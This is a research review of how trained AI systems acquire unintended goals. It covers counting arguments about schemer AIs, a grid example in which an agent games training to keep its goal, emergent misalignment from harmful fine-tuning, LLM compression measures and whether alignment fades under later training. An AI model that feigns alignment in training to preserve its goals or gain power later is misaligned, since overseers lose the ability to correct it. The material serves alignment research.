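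### Arguments from storage and speed

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analysed networks that search for actions or plans that score well on an objective stored inside the network. That objective can differ from the one that training rewards. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors could learn to seek either doors or red things. Its behaviour would reveal which it had learned only in a maze with blue doors or red objects that aren't doors.

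The argument from storage is that many objectives fit the training environment as well as the intended one does, and some of them probably take fewer bits to store. Because training tends to find simple solutions, it will tend to produce a network with one of these simpler substitutes. A substitute takes especially few bits to store if it refers to something the network can observe directly. For example, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but early humans could not observe genes, and people care about food and pain instead.

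The argument from speed is that pursuing a good substitute for the intended objective takes less reasoning than pursuing the objective itself. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip that reasoning. This advantage lasts only while pursuing the substitute also serves the intended objective.

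Scarce storage and scarce time both favour substitutes, but they disagree about whether a network will have an explicit objective at all. A general method for solving mazes takes fewer bits to describe than every turn in one long maze, so scarce storage favours a network that searches. Scarce computing time favours stored habits. The variety of tasks matters too. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits of optimisation for $N$ kinds of task, each with its own solution. If the network does $x$ bits of searching for itself on each task, and building that ability uses up $f(x)$ bits of training, each task receives

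$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

If $f(x)=x^2$, a formula invented for illustration, the best amount of searching $x$ is $N/2$, as long as $P$ is large enough. It therefore grows tenfold when the number of kinds of task, $N$, does. A resource-rational forecast of an agent's goals thus depends on both how varied the tasks are and which resource is scarce.

Hubinger and colleagues also based their conclusion about substitutes on learning dynamics. A cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep has to predict how its movements affect the sweeping. A robot whose goal is a clean room also has to predict how sweeping affects the room, and that knowledge is useless until it can sweep. Training improves a network in small steps, so it would probably learn the sweeping goal first even if storage were unlimited.

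### Counting possible goals

Simplicity matters more if an agent can understand that it is in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to reach corner B of a grid as often as possible, while training rewards corner A. The agent acts five times, and training can change its goal only after the first two. If it goes to B first, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A the first two times, it keeps its goal and reaches B three times.

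Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power for itself or other AIs later. His counting argument is that schemers can earn a high reward with a very wide range of goals, whereas other systems need fairly specific ones, so training should be more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal. A related argument is that a schemer's goal can be very simple, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to perform well in training.

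Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 problems gives wrong answers to the rest, yet the network could solve new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fit their training data but fail on new data, and these networks' parameters were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

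Belrose and Pope think the counting argument wrongly treats every possible outcome as equally likely. They also point out that "simple" is ambiguous. If a simple goal is one with a short description, in a language that gives likely outcomes short descriptions, then calling a goal simple is just another way of calling it likely.

In the discussion that followed, Hubinger and others replied that one should count parameter settings, not functions. If a function needs $k$ bits of a network's parameters to be fixed and the rest can take any value, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all settings produces it. A function that needs 20 fewer bits is then about a million times as common. This explains why networks generalise, since a rule for addition takes far fewer bits than a table of arbitrary answers. It also allows a revised counting argument, because a thousand unintended goals that each need ten more bits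 than the intended one are together about as likely as the intended one.

The dispute therefore depends on how many bits each goal takes in a real network, which neither side measured. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) limits the inference to cases where there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. A bias towards simplicity is such a reason if the intended goal is simple for the network, but if an unintended goal is simpler, the bias is a reason to expect that goal instead. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objections weaken one reason to expect scheming, but they don't justify a figure that low.

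Carlsmith doubted that training could always reach a schemer's goal, even if that goal would earn more reward, because every small change along the way would have to improve the reward too. For example, slightly lengthening the period over which an agent satisfies its curiosity may not turn it into a schemer, and so may not increase its reward. But he did not rule out such a path, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable when a network has many parameters.

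Carlsmith and his critics also agree that a network may not store a goal in a separate place. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the rules might fail in another market. Carlsmith concludes that minds with limited resources and a limited range of tasks will rely partly on habits like these. Belrose and Pope add that a planner ready to serve any goal has to keep information that its present goal doesn't require. Resource rationality may therefore predict a collection of habits instead of a simple goal. If so, comparing the lengths of possible goals does little to predict what the agent will do.

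### A coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In the best-known example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin.

Going right may have been a simpler goal than collecting the coin, but it also worked during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay noted that an enormous number of strange goals would also have fitted those levels. The agent still learned the intended goal from a few informative examples, which counts against the view that training must rule out every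 alternative one by one.

The experiment did not vary the agent's capacity, so it can't show whether economy explains the original choice. It also covered only one unintended goal in one game. Developing a theory of which goals agents take up requires many agents with different training, and many tests of each.

### Maze agents with one or two goals

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a coloured shape in an 8-by-8 maze, which the agents saw as an image. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the shape and lost 0.1 for every other step, and each attempt ended after at most 200 steps.

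The 12 objects combined three colors (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each. They then trained copies of these agents, each on one of the eight red or black objects, which gave another 96 agents. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

The tests added green objects and two new shapes, and each maze contained two different objects. Every agent made 100 attempts with each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had never rewarded an agent for choosing between two such objects, so its choices could have been erratic.

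To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Such scores can fit only if the agent's preferences are roughly consistent. For example, an agent that favours A over B and B over C must also favour A over C. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

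Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects. But an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds, so the stronger feature depended on the particular colour and shape. Black mattered least, and the maze walls were also black.

Agents often kept preferences from early training. An agent that learned to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Agents that had trained on a wider variety of features also pursued more of the objects in the tests.

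When the two training goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent that first learned to seek a different red object and then trained on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses, because its attraction to red was already enough to lead it to the new goal. Brown and Young compare this blocking effect with gradient starvation. Because of blocking, reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

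### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from a description of the training alone. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, $w$, one for each colour and shape in the tests. If $\phi$ marks which features an object has, its value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot Sw$$

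The matrix $S$ sets how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others. An agent can choose to reach either of two objects or neither, and the higher an object's value, the more likely the agent is to choose it.

The method simulates training by improving $w$ in small steps, starting each stage from where the last one ended. In training without a second object in the maze, the steps continue until the value of the goal approaches a target, $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ allows for imperfect performance. The final result is approximately

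$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

The numerator is the gap between the goal's current value and the target. If the agent already values the goal enough, the gap is zero, so the agent learns nothing new.

A simplified example shows how this produces both lasting preferences and blocked ones. Suppose the target is 1, crosses gain value twice as fast as red or diamonds, and training on one feature doesn't affect the others. An agent trained only on red crosses gives 1/3 to red and 2/3 to crosses. An agent trained first on red diamonds gives 1/2 to red and 1/2 to diamonds. When it moves on to red crosses, red already supplies half the target, so only 1/2 remains to divide between red and crosses. It ends with 2/3 for red, 1/3 for crosses and 1/2 for diamonds. Crosses have half the value they would have had without the earlier training,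 and diamonds keep their old value because the new training doesn't include them.

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, which all the agents shared. They also trained agents in mazes with a second, worthless object, which brought the total to 298. They measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, where 0 is perfect, and compared their method with simpler versions:

| Prediction method | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
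|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of training | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Features can't affect one another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage of training | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The right-hand column shows the harder test, because the method had to predict the effects of a second stage without data from any agents that had one. In the fit to all agents, the full method picked the preferred object in 88% of pairs with a clear preference. The figure fell to 79% when Brown and Young left out attempts in which the agent reached neither object. Any method that adds up the values of separate features will make some error, since even fitting those values directly to each agent's choices left an error of 0.125.

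Knowing what an agent had trained on earlier improved the predictions substantially. Knowing the order helped only a little on average, though order had strong effects mainly when two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young trained just one agent for each sequence of goals, so some of the remaining error may come from each agent's random starting point.

These agents had different goals despite having the same design and the same last stage of training, so the best solution to the final task can't by itself explain their goals. They probably had spare capacity, in which case resource rationality doesn't predict whether they would keep a preference for a goal that no longer appears. Learning dynamics can explain why they kept it.

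### When harmful training spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical or financial advice has a similar effect. A model that behaved badly only in the area it was trained on would fit the training data equally well.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Anna Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. Economy could explain why. A model that has learned from pretraining what harmful advice looks like might need only one general change to give more of it, whereas giving harmful advice only about medicine requires an extra condition. The broad solution would then reach a given training loss with a smaller change to the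 parameters. It could also be more stable, meaning that small disturbances to the parameters would raise its loss less.

Li and colleagues propose a different predictor, how closely a question resembles the training data. They collected 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before any harmful training, they recorded each model's internal activity for every question and measured its distance from the average activity for the harmful training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and had another language model rate how harmful each answer was.

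Questions closer to the training data received more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. In the original models it was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning. The correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. It also uses the best layer in each model, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

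The form of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, and code as requests for advice, while keeping the content the same. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A general switch to harmful behaviour shouldn't depend so much on format.

Li and colleagues found that the direction harmful training strengthens in a model's activity can depend on the training data, whereas earlier work had suggested that all such training strengthens the same one. The directions from training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice were very similar, but those from bad medical advice and from insecure code were almost unrelated. In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model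 raised it to 15.3%.

These results rule out the simplest economical explanation, a single change that makes a model equally harmful everywhere. They don't rule out a general change whose effect weakens with distance. Li and colleagues also did not compare the efficiency or stability of broad and narrow solutions. Adding a few random tokens to a question could change how harmful the answers were, but distance hardly predicted those changes. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the harmfulness of answers predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

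Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether a model's training history changes how easily it becomes misaligned. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The first round of bad advice produced emergent misalignment, which about 40 examples of good advice sharply reduced. The model stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice, as if the good advice had made it resistant.

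But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. Answer length therefore explained most of the apparent lasting effect of training history. Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce a sudden internal change that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment. Their experiments used one model and mainly one subject, so they show that the effect can be fragile, but not that it is generally an artefact.

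### Economy, salience and training history

Salience, or how readily a network's behaviour comes to depend on a feature, has been the best predictor so far. In the mazes, Brown and Young estimated it from agents with one goal and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. Also accounting for earlier training goals made those predictions much better. In language models, distance from the training data plays a similar role, and researchers can measure it before fine-tuning. The evidence that training history matters is weaker in these models, because answer length explained much of the apparent resistance that Rao and colleagues found.

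Economy has not been tested in an equivalent way. None of these experiments held training constant and varied only capacity to see whether the agent's goal changed. Rao and colleagues used two sizes of adapter and saw similar patterns of misalignment and recovery with both. But the larger adapter also covered more of the network and was trained at a lower learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate capacity.

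Salience and economy may also overlap, since a feature could be salient partly because the network needs little capacity to represent it. The task explains some of the differences in the mazes. Black is a poor guide to a goal when the walls are black too, so an agent does better to rely on shape, whether or not its capacity is limited. But usefulness in the maze doesn't explain why crosses influenced the agents so much more than diamonds did. To show that economy explains it, researchers would have to work out how much capacity each shape requires and use that to predict the agents' preferences before training them.

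## How far large language models compress their data

If training leads a network to keep only what serves its objective, its activity should lose irrelevant information about the input as training goes on. For years researchers disagreed about whether this happens even in small networks. More recently, researchers have looked for it in language models with billions of parameters and examined whether better compression goes with better performance.

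### The dispute over a compression phase

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that the information bottleneck explains how deep networks learn. They based this claim on a small network of tanh units, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1. According to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021), the network's layers first gained information about both the input and the correct answer, then lost information about the input. The training objective did not penalise complexity, so the compression seemed to come from ordinary training alone. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby credited this compression phase with the network's success on new examples.

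In a network without noise, two different inputs almost always produce slightly different activity, so the activity in principle identifies the input exactly. To get an estimate of information that can fall, researchers sort each unit's output into bins and ignore differences within a bin. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) showed that this method could create the appearance of compression. As weights grow during training, the outputs of tanh units pile up near −1 and 1. Nearly all of them then land in two bins, so each unit seems to carry only about one bit. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they spread over more bins as weights grow, and the estimated information keeps rising. Saxe and colleagues also found no evident causal link between compression and success on new examples.

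Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the units, which makes the true amount of information finite and able to change. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that they found a long compression phase in the original tanh experiment, which happened as the activity for different inputs gathered into clusters. Binned estimates track this clustering, though they fail to measure the true information in a noiseless network. Goldfeld and colleagues also proved that the number of samples any good estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of units, which rules out precise estimates for wide layers.

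*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites later experiments, published in 2019 by Marylou Gabrié and colleagues, showing that some ReLU networks can also compress when the input contains both relevant and irrelevant information. But *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) notes that researchers had verified the two phases only in tiny networks or in special networks that make the calculation easy.

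### Estimating the information in a whole model

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) describe the training of large language models as lossy compression, like an MP3 file that leaves out sounds people can't hear. To measure this compression, they ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model and recorded every layer's activity at every token. They divided each token's activity among 100 random directions, giving the largest shares to the closest directions. They then averaged these shares over all tokens to see how widely each layer's activity spreads. The entropy of the spread, $H(Z)$, is 1 if the activity covers all 100 directions evenly and 0 if it all falls on one. Finally, they averaged $H(Z)$ over the layers.

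Repeating the calculation for one token at a time gives the mutual information between the input $X$ and the activity $Z$:

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - \sum_x P(x)\,H(Z|x)$$

Here $H(Z|x)$ is the spread of activity when the current token is $x$. Conklin and colleagues call $I(X;Z)$ the model's complexity. They calculate its expressivity, $I(Y;Z)$, the same way, but with the text that follows, $Y$, in place of the input. In an invented example, if $H(Z)$ is 0.95 and the average spread is 0.85 for a given current token and 0.88 for a given next token, complexity is 0.10 and expressivity is 0.07. The researchers call expressivity divided by complexity, here 0.7, the model's optimality. At a ratio of 1, everything the model keeps about its input would help predict what comes next.

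Conklin and colleagues' estimates are fractions of a maximum. A choice among 100 directions can convey at most 6.6 bits, so the highest token complexity they measured in any released model, 0.15, is about one bit per layer. Picking one token out of 50,000 can take more than 15 bits. The measure therefore describes the broad arrangement of a model's activity, and a probe could recover much more information from that activity. The researchers present their estimates as a way to compare models, not as the true amount of information. Like the older binned estimates, these probably track clustering. But they ignore the overall size of the activity, so growing weights can't produce apparent compression as easily as they did in tanh networks.

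### Growth, then compression

OLMo2 is a family of open models released with copies saved throughout pretraining. In the model with 7 billion parameters, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. As the prediction loss levelled off, complexity began to fall while expressivity held roughly steady. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 7B model showed the same pattern on two other collections of text, and when the analysis used 50 directions instead of 100.

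When $X$ and $Y$ each covered three or four tokens instead of one, expressivity fell along with complexity, so by this measure the model lost some relevant information as well as irrelevant detail. Conklin and colleagues suggest that longer stretches of preceding and following text are so alike that a model can't compress one without the other. But the model's next-token predictions did not get worse in this period, so the estimate may also miss some of the information the model uses.

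In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how many dimensions a model's activity effectively uses. They found three phases of pretraining, including one in which the number of dimensions grew substantially. They also showed that such phases can arise when a network with narrow layers learns to predict tokens of very unequal frequency. Limited width and learning dynamics may therefore both contribute to these phases.

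The OLMo2 model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but not the second. Its complexity and expressivity fluctuated, and it slowly moved away from the bound. An optimal network with limited capacity would keep fewer bits, but it would still keep the most useful ones. Measured by distance from the bound, the small model kept a worse selection of bits than the large models did.

Conklin and colleagues suspect that a model needs a minimum size to compress a given amount of data, and results from other models partly support this. OLMo2 1B, trained on 4 trillion tokens (about 4,000 per parameter), and SmolLM2 1.7B, trained on about 6,500 tokens per parameter, both failed to approach the bound. Pythia 1.4B, trained on about 210 tokens per parameter, went through both phases. But Pythia 6.9B, with about 43 tokens per parameter, was still in its first phase when training ended, probably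 because it had trained too little. A model can therefore lack the second phase either because it is too small for its data or because its training stopped too soon. These model families also differ in their data and training methods, so we can't tell from this comparison where the threshold lies.

### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 open-weight models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Average performance had a rank correlation of 0.52 with optimality, −0.38 with complexity and 0.08 with expressivity. The better models thus tended to keep less information about the current token, without keeping more about the next one. A larger share of the information they kept was also about the few tokens before the current one.

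Optimality correlated with performance in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not with following precise instructions, such as those on format and word count (correlation 0.07).

These results are correlational. Good data and a well-chosen training method could improve both a model's compression and its scores. Models from the same family also share much of their design and data, so 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent experiments. Conklin and colleagues propose stopping pretraining when optimality no longer rises, or using optimality to choose among saved copies of a model. Testing those proposals would show whether the measure is useful in practice, but showing that compression improves performance would require an experiment that changes compression directly.

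### How close the models are to optimal

Conklin and colleagues conclude that models approach an optimal compression of their training data. In any model, activity computed from the preceding text can't contain more information about what follows (expressivity) than about the preceding text itself (complexity). The researchers use this limit as their bound and treat compression as optimal when the two are equal.

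The true bound is usually tighter. Suppose the input is a yes-or-no fact, with even odds, that predicts a yes-or-no outcome correctly 90% of the time. An encoding that keeps the whole fact has a ratio of 0.53, and no encoding can exceed 0.64, however little information it keeps. Both figures come from the best possible encodings, so the ratio depends partly on how much information a model keeps, as well as on which information it keeps. Some of the correlation between optimality and performance may therefore come from low complexity. The researchers tried to calculate the exact bound, but their method stopped converging for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens.

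The bound also requires $X$ to be all of the preceding text. Conklin and colleagues could use at most four tokens, because longer sequences recur too rarely, and their main correlations use only one. A model's activity also depends on earlier text, which can help it predict what follows, so expressivity could exceed complexity when $X$ is this short. Expressivity did appear to exceed complexity in some of the four-token estimates, which the researchers attribute to noise.

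Such short stretches would miss much of what matters to the office agent. If a colleague refused permission 300 tokens earlier, the agent's activity might represent the refusal accurately, but an estimate based on the last four tokens would barely reflect it. Averaging over layers also hides differences between them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes models that compress strongly in their middle layers and expand again in later ones to predict particular tokens. The compressed middle layers help with tasks such as searching for similar texts, while next-token prediction benefits from the model's full depth.

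The results are good evidence that larger models lose some detail about individual tokens during pretraining, as the theory predicts, but much weaker evidence that the information they keep is the best possible choice.

### Preferred answers and human values

Conklin and colleagues also measured what they call preference information, the mutual information between a model's activity and a label marking an answer as preferred or rejected. They used 10,000 samples from Tülu, a dataset that pairs each prompt with one answer of each kind. Preference information correlated with benchmark performance (0.76) more strongly than optimality did, and it also predicted instruction following (0.39).

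Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, consistently increased preference information in the Llama models but hardly changed their complexity. Among Google's Gemma models, only the most recent release, Gemma 3, showed a consistent increase. Conklin and colleagues infer that most compression happens during pretraining and that post-training changes what information the model retains.

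A preference label records which answer someone preferred but not why, so it doesn't represent human values. One answer may be more accurate, another better organised, and a third more respectful of a colleague's wishes, but all three get the same label. Conklin and colleagues note that Tülu often rewards relevance and correctness. A model that recognises correct answers would have high preference information and do well at mathematics, which could explain much of the 0.76 correlation.

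Each preference label also contains at most one bit of information. Suppose consent decides the preference in one pair out of ten thousand, and a model predicts every other label perfectly but can only guess in that pair. On average, it loses less than a thousandth of a bit of preference information per label. Preference information could therefore rise throughout post-training even as the model represented consent less accurately.

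In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin argues that training on preferences reorganises the compression and pushes out information useful only for continuing text. The small change in complexity does not directly support this claim, though a model could replace one kind of information with another and keep the total constant. An interview reported in Bhatia's *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting* (2026) leaves open how post-training affects information. The effect may depend on the training method. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example answers or preferences expanded the dimensions a model used, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced them and made outputs less diverse.

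### Human and model concepts

Another way to judge compression is to compare a model's categories with people's. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from three classic psychology studies. For each of more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they grouped the items by how similar the model's internal representations of them were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' groups matched the human categories at about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

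The models did worse at distinctions within a category. People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The researchers compared human ratings of typicality with how close each item's representation was to that of its category's name. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2.

To compare the overall trade-off, Shani and colleagues scored each way of dividing the items $X$ into categories $C$ by

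$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category provides about which item it is. For example, 48 items in eight equal categories give three bits. $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its category. Shani and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. A lower score is better, and the models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. The researchers concluded that models compress aggressively while people keep richer distinctions.

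The comparison is strongly biased towards the models. The researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, an algorithm that searches for groups with the smallest possible $D$, and then used $D$ to score them. They also measured distances within each model's representations, and people did not form their categories to fit those distances. Human categories would probably lose this comparison even if they were ideal for human purposes. A fairer test would measure $D$ from people's judgements of similarity. Across 13 models, $\mathcal{L}$ also had no statistically significant correlation with performance on a standard test of knowledge (−0.20).

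Research on colour names casts doubt on the claim that human categories are inefficient. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) cite evidence that human colour categories come close to the best information-bottleneck trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. In their own experiments, language models repeatedly learned and passed on artificial colour-naming systems that were initially random. The systems became more efficient, as they do when people pass them on. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of trade-offs found in human languages, while the other models settled on simpler systems. This partly supports the idea that models compress more than people, but it doesn't imply that people compress badly.

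A follow-up study, *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026), tested whether coarse grouping means that a model has lost finer distinctions. The researchers gave seven models, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, 36,308 Reddit comments that people had labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. The models' activity separated most clearly into two groups, roughly positive and negative. Fear and nervousness often fell into the same group, as did grief and sadness.

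Linear probes could still recover much of the detail. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.36 to 0.40 across the 28 labels, where 1 is perfect. Because the probes had to separate all the labels at once, these scores don't show that they could distinguish every close pair. The researchers also didn't test whether the models used the distinctions when writing. A model could similarly group willing and reluctant consent together broadly and still carry information about the difference.

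## Whether values fade when later training stops rewarding them

Suppose developers teach the office agent to ask before it moves a colleague's file, then train it for another 10,000 steps, rewarding only finished tasks. The later training might remove what the agent learned about consent, stop the agent from using it, or do neither. If the network has spare capacity, the theory of limited capacity doesn't predict which will happen. The maze agents described earlier kept preferences for goals that had disappeared from their training, but language models differ from those agents in many ways.

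### Weight decay, interference and penalties for change

Weight decay multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each training step:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. The gradient normally rebuilds the weights that help lower the loss. A weight that receives no gradient only shrinks, and after $T$ steps about $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$ of it remains. With plausible settings for fine-tuning (a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 and 10,000 steps), the weight shrinks by about 1%. Halving it would take almost 700,000 steps. Pretraining uses higher learning rates for much longer. At an average rate of 0.00015, 500,000 steps with the same decay leave about 0.06% of the weight.

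Any amount of weight decay makes it optimal to shrink a weight to zero if it contributes nothing to the reward, but fine-tuning ends long before the network reaches that optimum. Decay can even protect earlier behaviour if developers freeze the original weights and train only a new adapter, because decay on the adapter pulls the model back towards what it did before.

*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) reports a simulation of 10,000 separate memories, each a single number, that appeared at very unequal frequencies. Every 32 updates, all the memories shrank by 1.5%. Longer training at first preserved rarer memories, but decay eventually limited how rare a memory could be and still be retained. If each appearance closes a fifth of the gap to full strength, a memory has to appear about once every 430 updates to average half strength. Decay in this simulation was about 470 times as fast as in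 the fine-tuning example above, so the simulation is a better guide to what very long training might remove than to what fine-tuning does.

Interference can act much faster than decay, because new examples change weights that old behaviour also relies on. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, analyse this in a simple memory that links a key, which represents what a fact is about, to an answer. While the memory learns $n$ new facts, the internal activity $h_a$ for an old fact $a$ changes at the rate

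$$\dot{h}_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b$$

where $k_b \cdot k_a$ is the overlap between the keys of new fact $b$ and old fact $a$, and $\delta_b$ is the error signal from the new fact. If the keys don't overlap, the old fact is safe. If all the keys overlap and the errors all point the same way, every old fact moves in that direction together. Requests that raise a question of consent involve the same files, colleagues and messages as other office tasks, so training on those tasks could change how the agent handles consent even if no example mentions it.

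Developers often add a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour. A common objective is to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a saved copy of the earlier model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ is zero when two models give every response the same probability, and grows as they come apart. When the reward ignores consent, this penalty gives the model a reason to go on asking.

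The penalty does little to directly preserve the habit of asking for consent if consent is rarely at issue, because it is averaged over training prompts. Suppose the earlier model asked for permission 99% of the time and the new one asks half the time. The divergence on those prompts is about 1.6. If they make up one prompt in 10,000 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the change adds only 0.000016 to the loss. Situations that never come up in training add nothing. The penalty may protect consent more by limiting changes to everyday behaviour, which also limits interference.

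### Large datasets and small ones

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models retain what they learn in pretraining more firmly than what they learn in alignment training, the fine-tuning meant to make them safe and helpful. Because a model that predicts text better can also compress it further, they treat training on several datasets as compressing them together. A model of limited size compresses the combined data best by fitting the largest dataset, which is the pretraining data.

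Their theorem concerns a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, a smaller alignment dataset $D_2$, and a still smaller dataset $D_3$ for further training. Let $k$ be the size of $D_1$ divided by that of $D_2$, and $l$ the size of $D_3$ divided by that of $D_2$. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, then as $l$ grows from near zero,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

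where $\Theta$ means that the two sides match up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, further training therefore changes the compression of the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast.

The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow Pareto distributions (which have a few very large values and many small ones) with the same parameters. It also assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. Real fine-tuning starts from an already trained model and uses only the new data, so the pretraining data no longer compete for capacity. Any tendency to return to pretrained behaviour would have to come from the weights that pretraining produced.

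The theorem also predicts the relative size of the changes better than their direction. Ji and colleagues define $\gamma$ so that it rises as compression improves, but they interpret a rise as damage. Taken literally, their formula for $\gamma_2$ implies that a little unrelated data slightly improves the compression of the alignment data. This makes sense under their assumptions, because the pretraining data dominate the mixture, and adding independent data spreads the model's probability more evenly across possible texts. Evidence that alignment suffers therefore has to come from experiments.

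Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints, or copies of a model, during a run of fine-tuning. They then trained later checkpoints to imitate the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones. The first direction, back towards the pretrained model, gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. But loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and earlier checkpoints may give more predictable ones.

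In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the initial training lost its effects faster at first, then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The pattern was similar when they taught negative reviews first and then positive ones, so the effect isn't specific to good behaviour.

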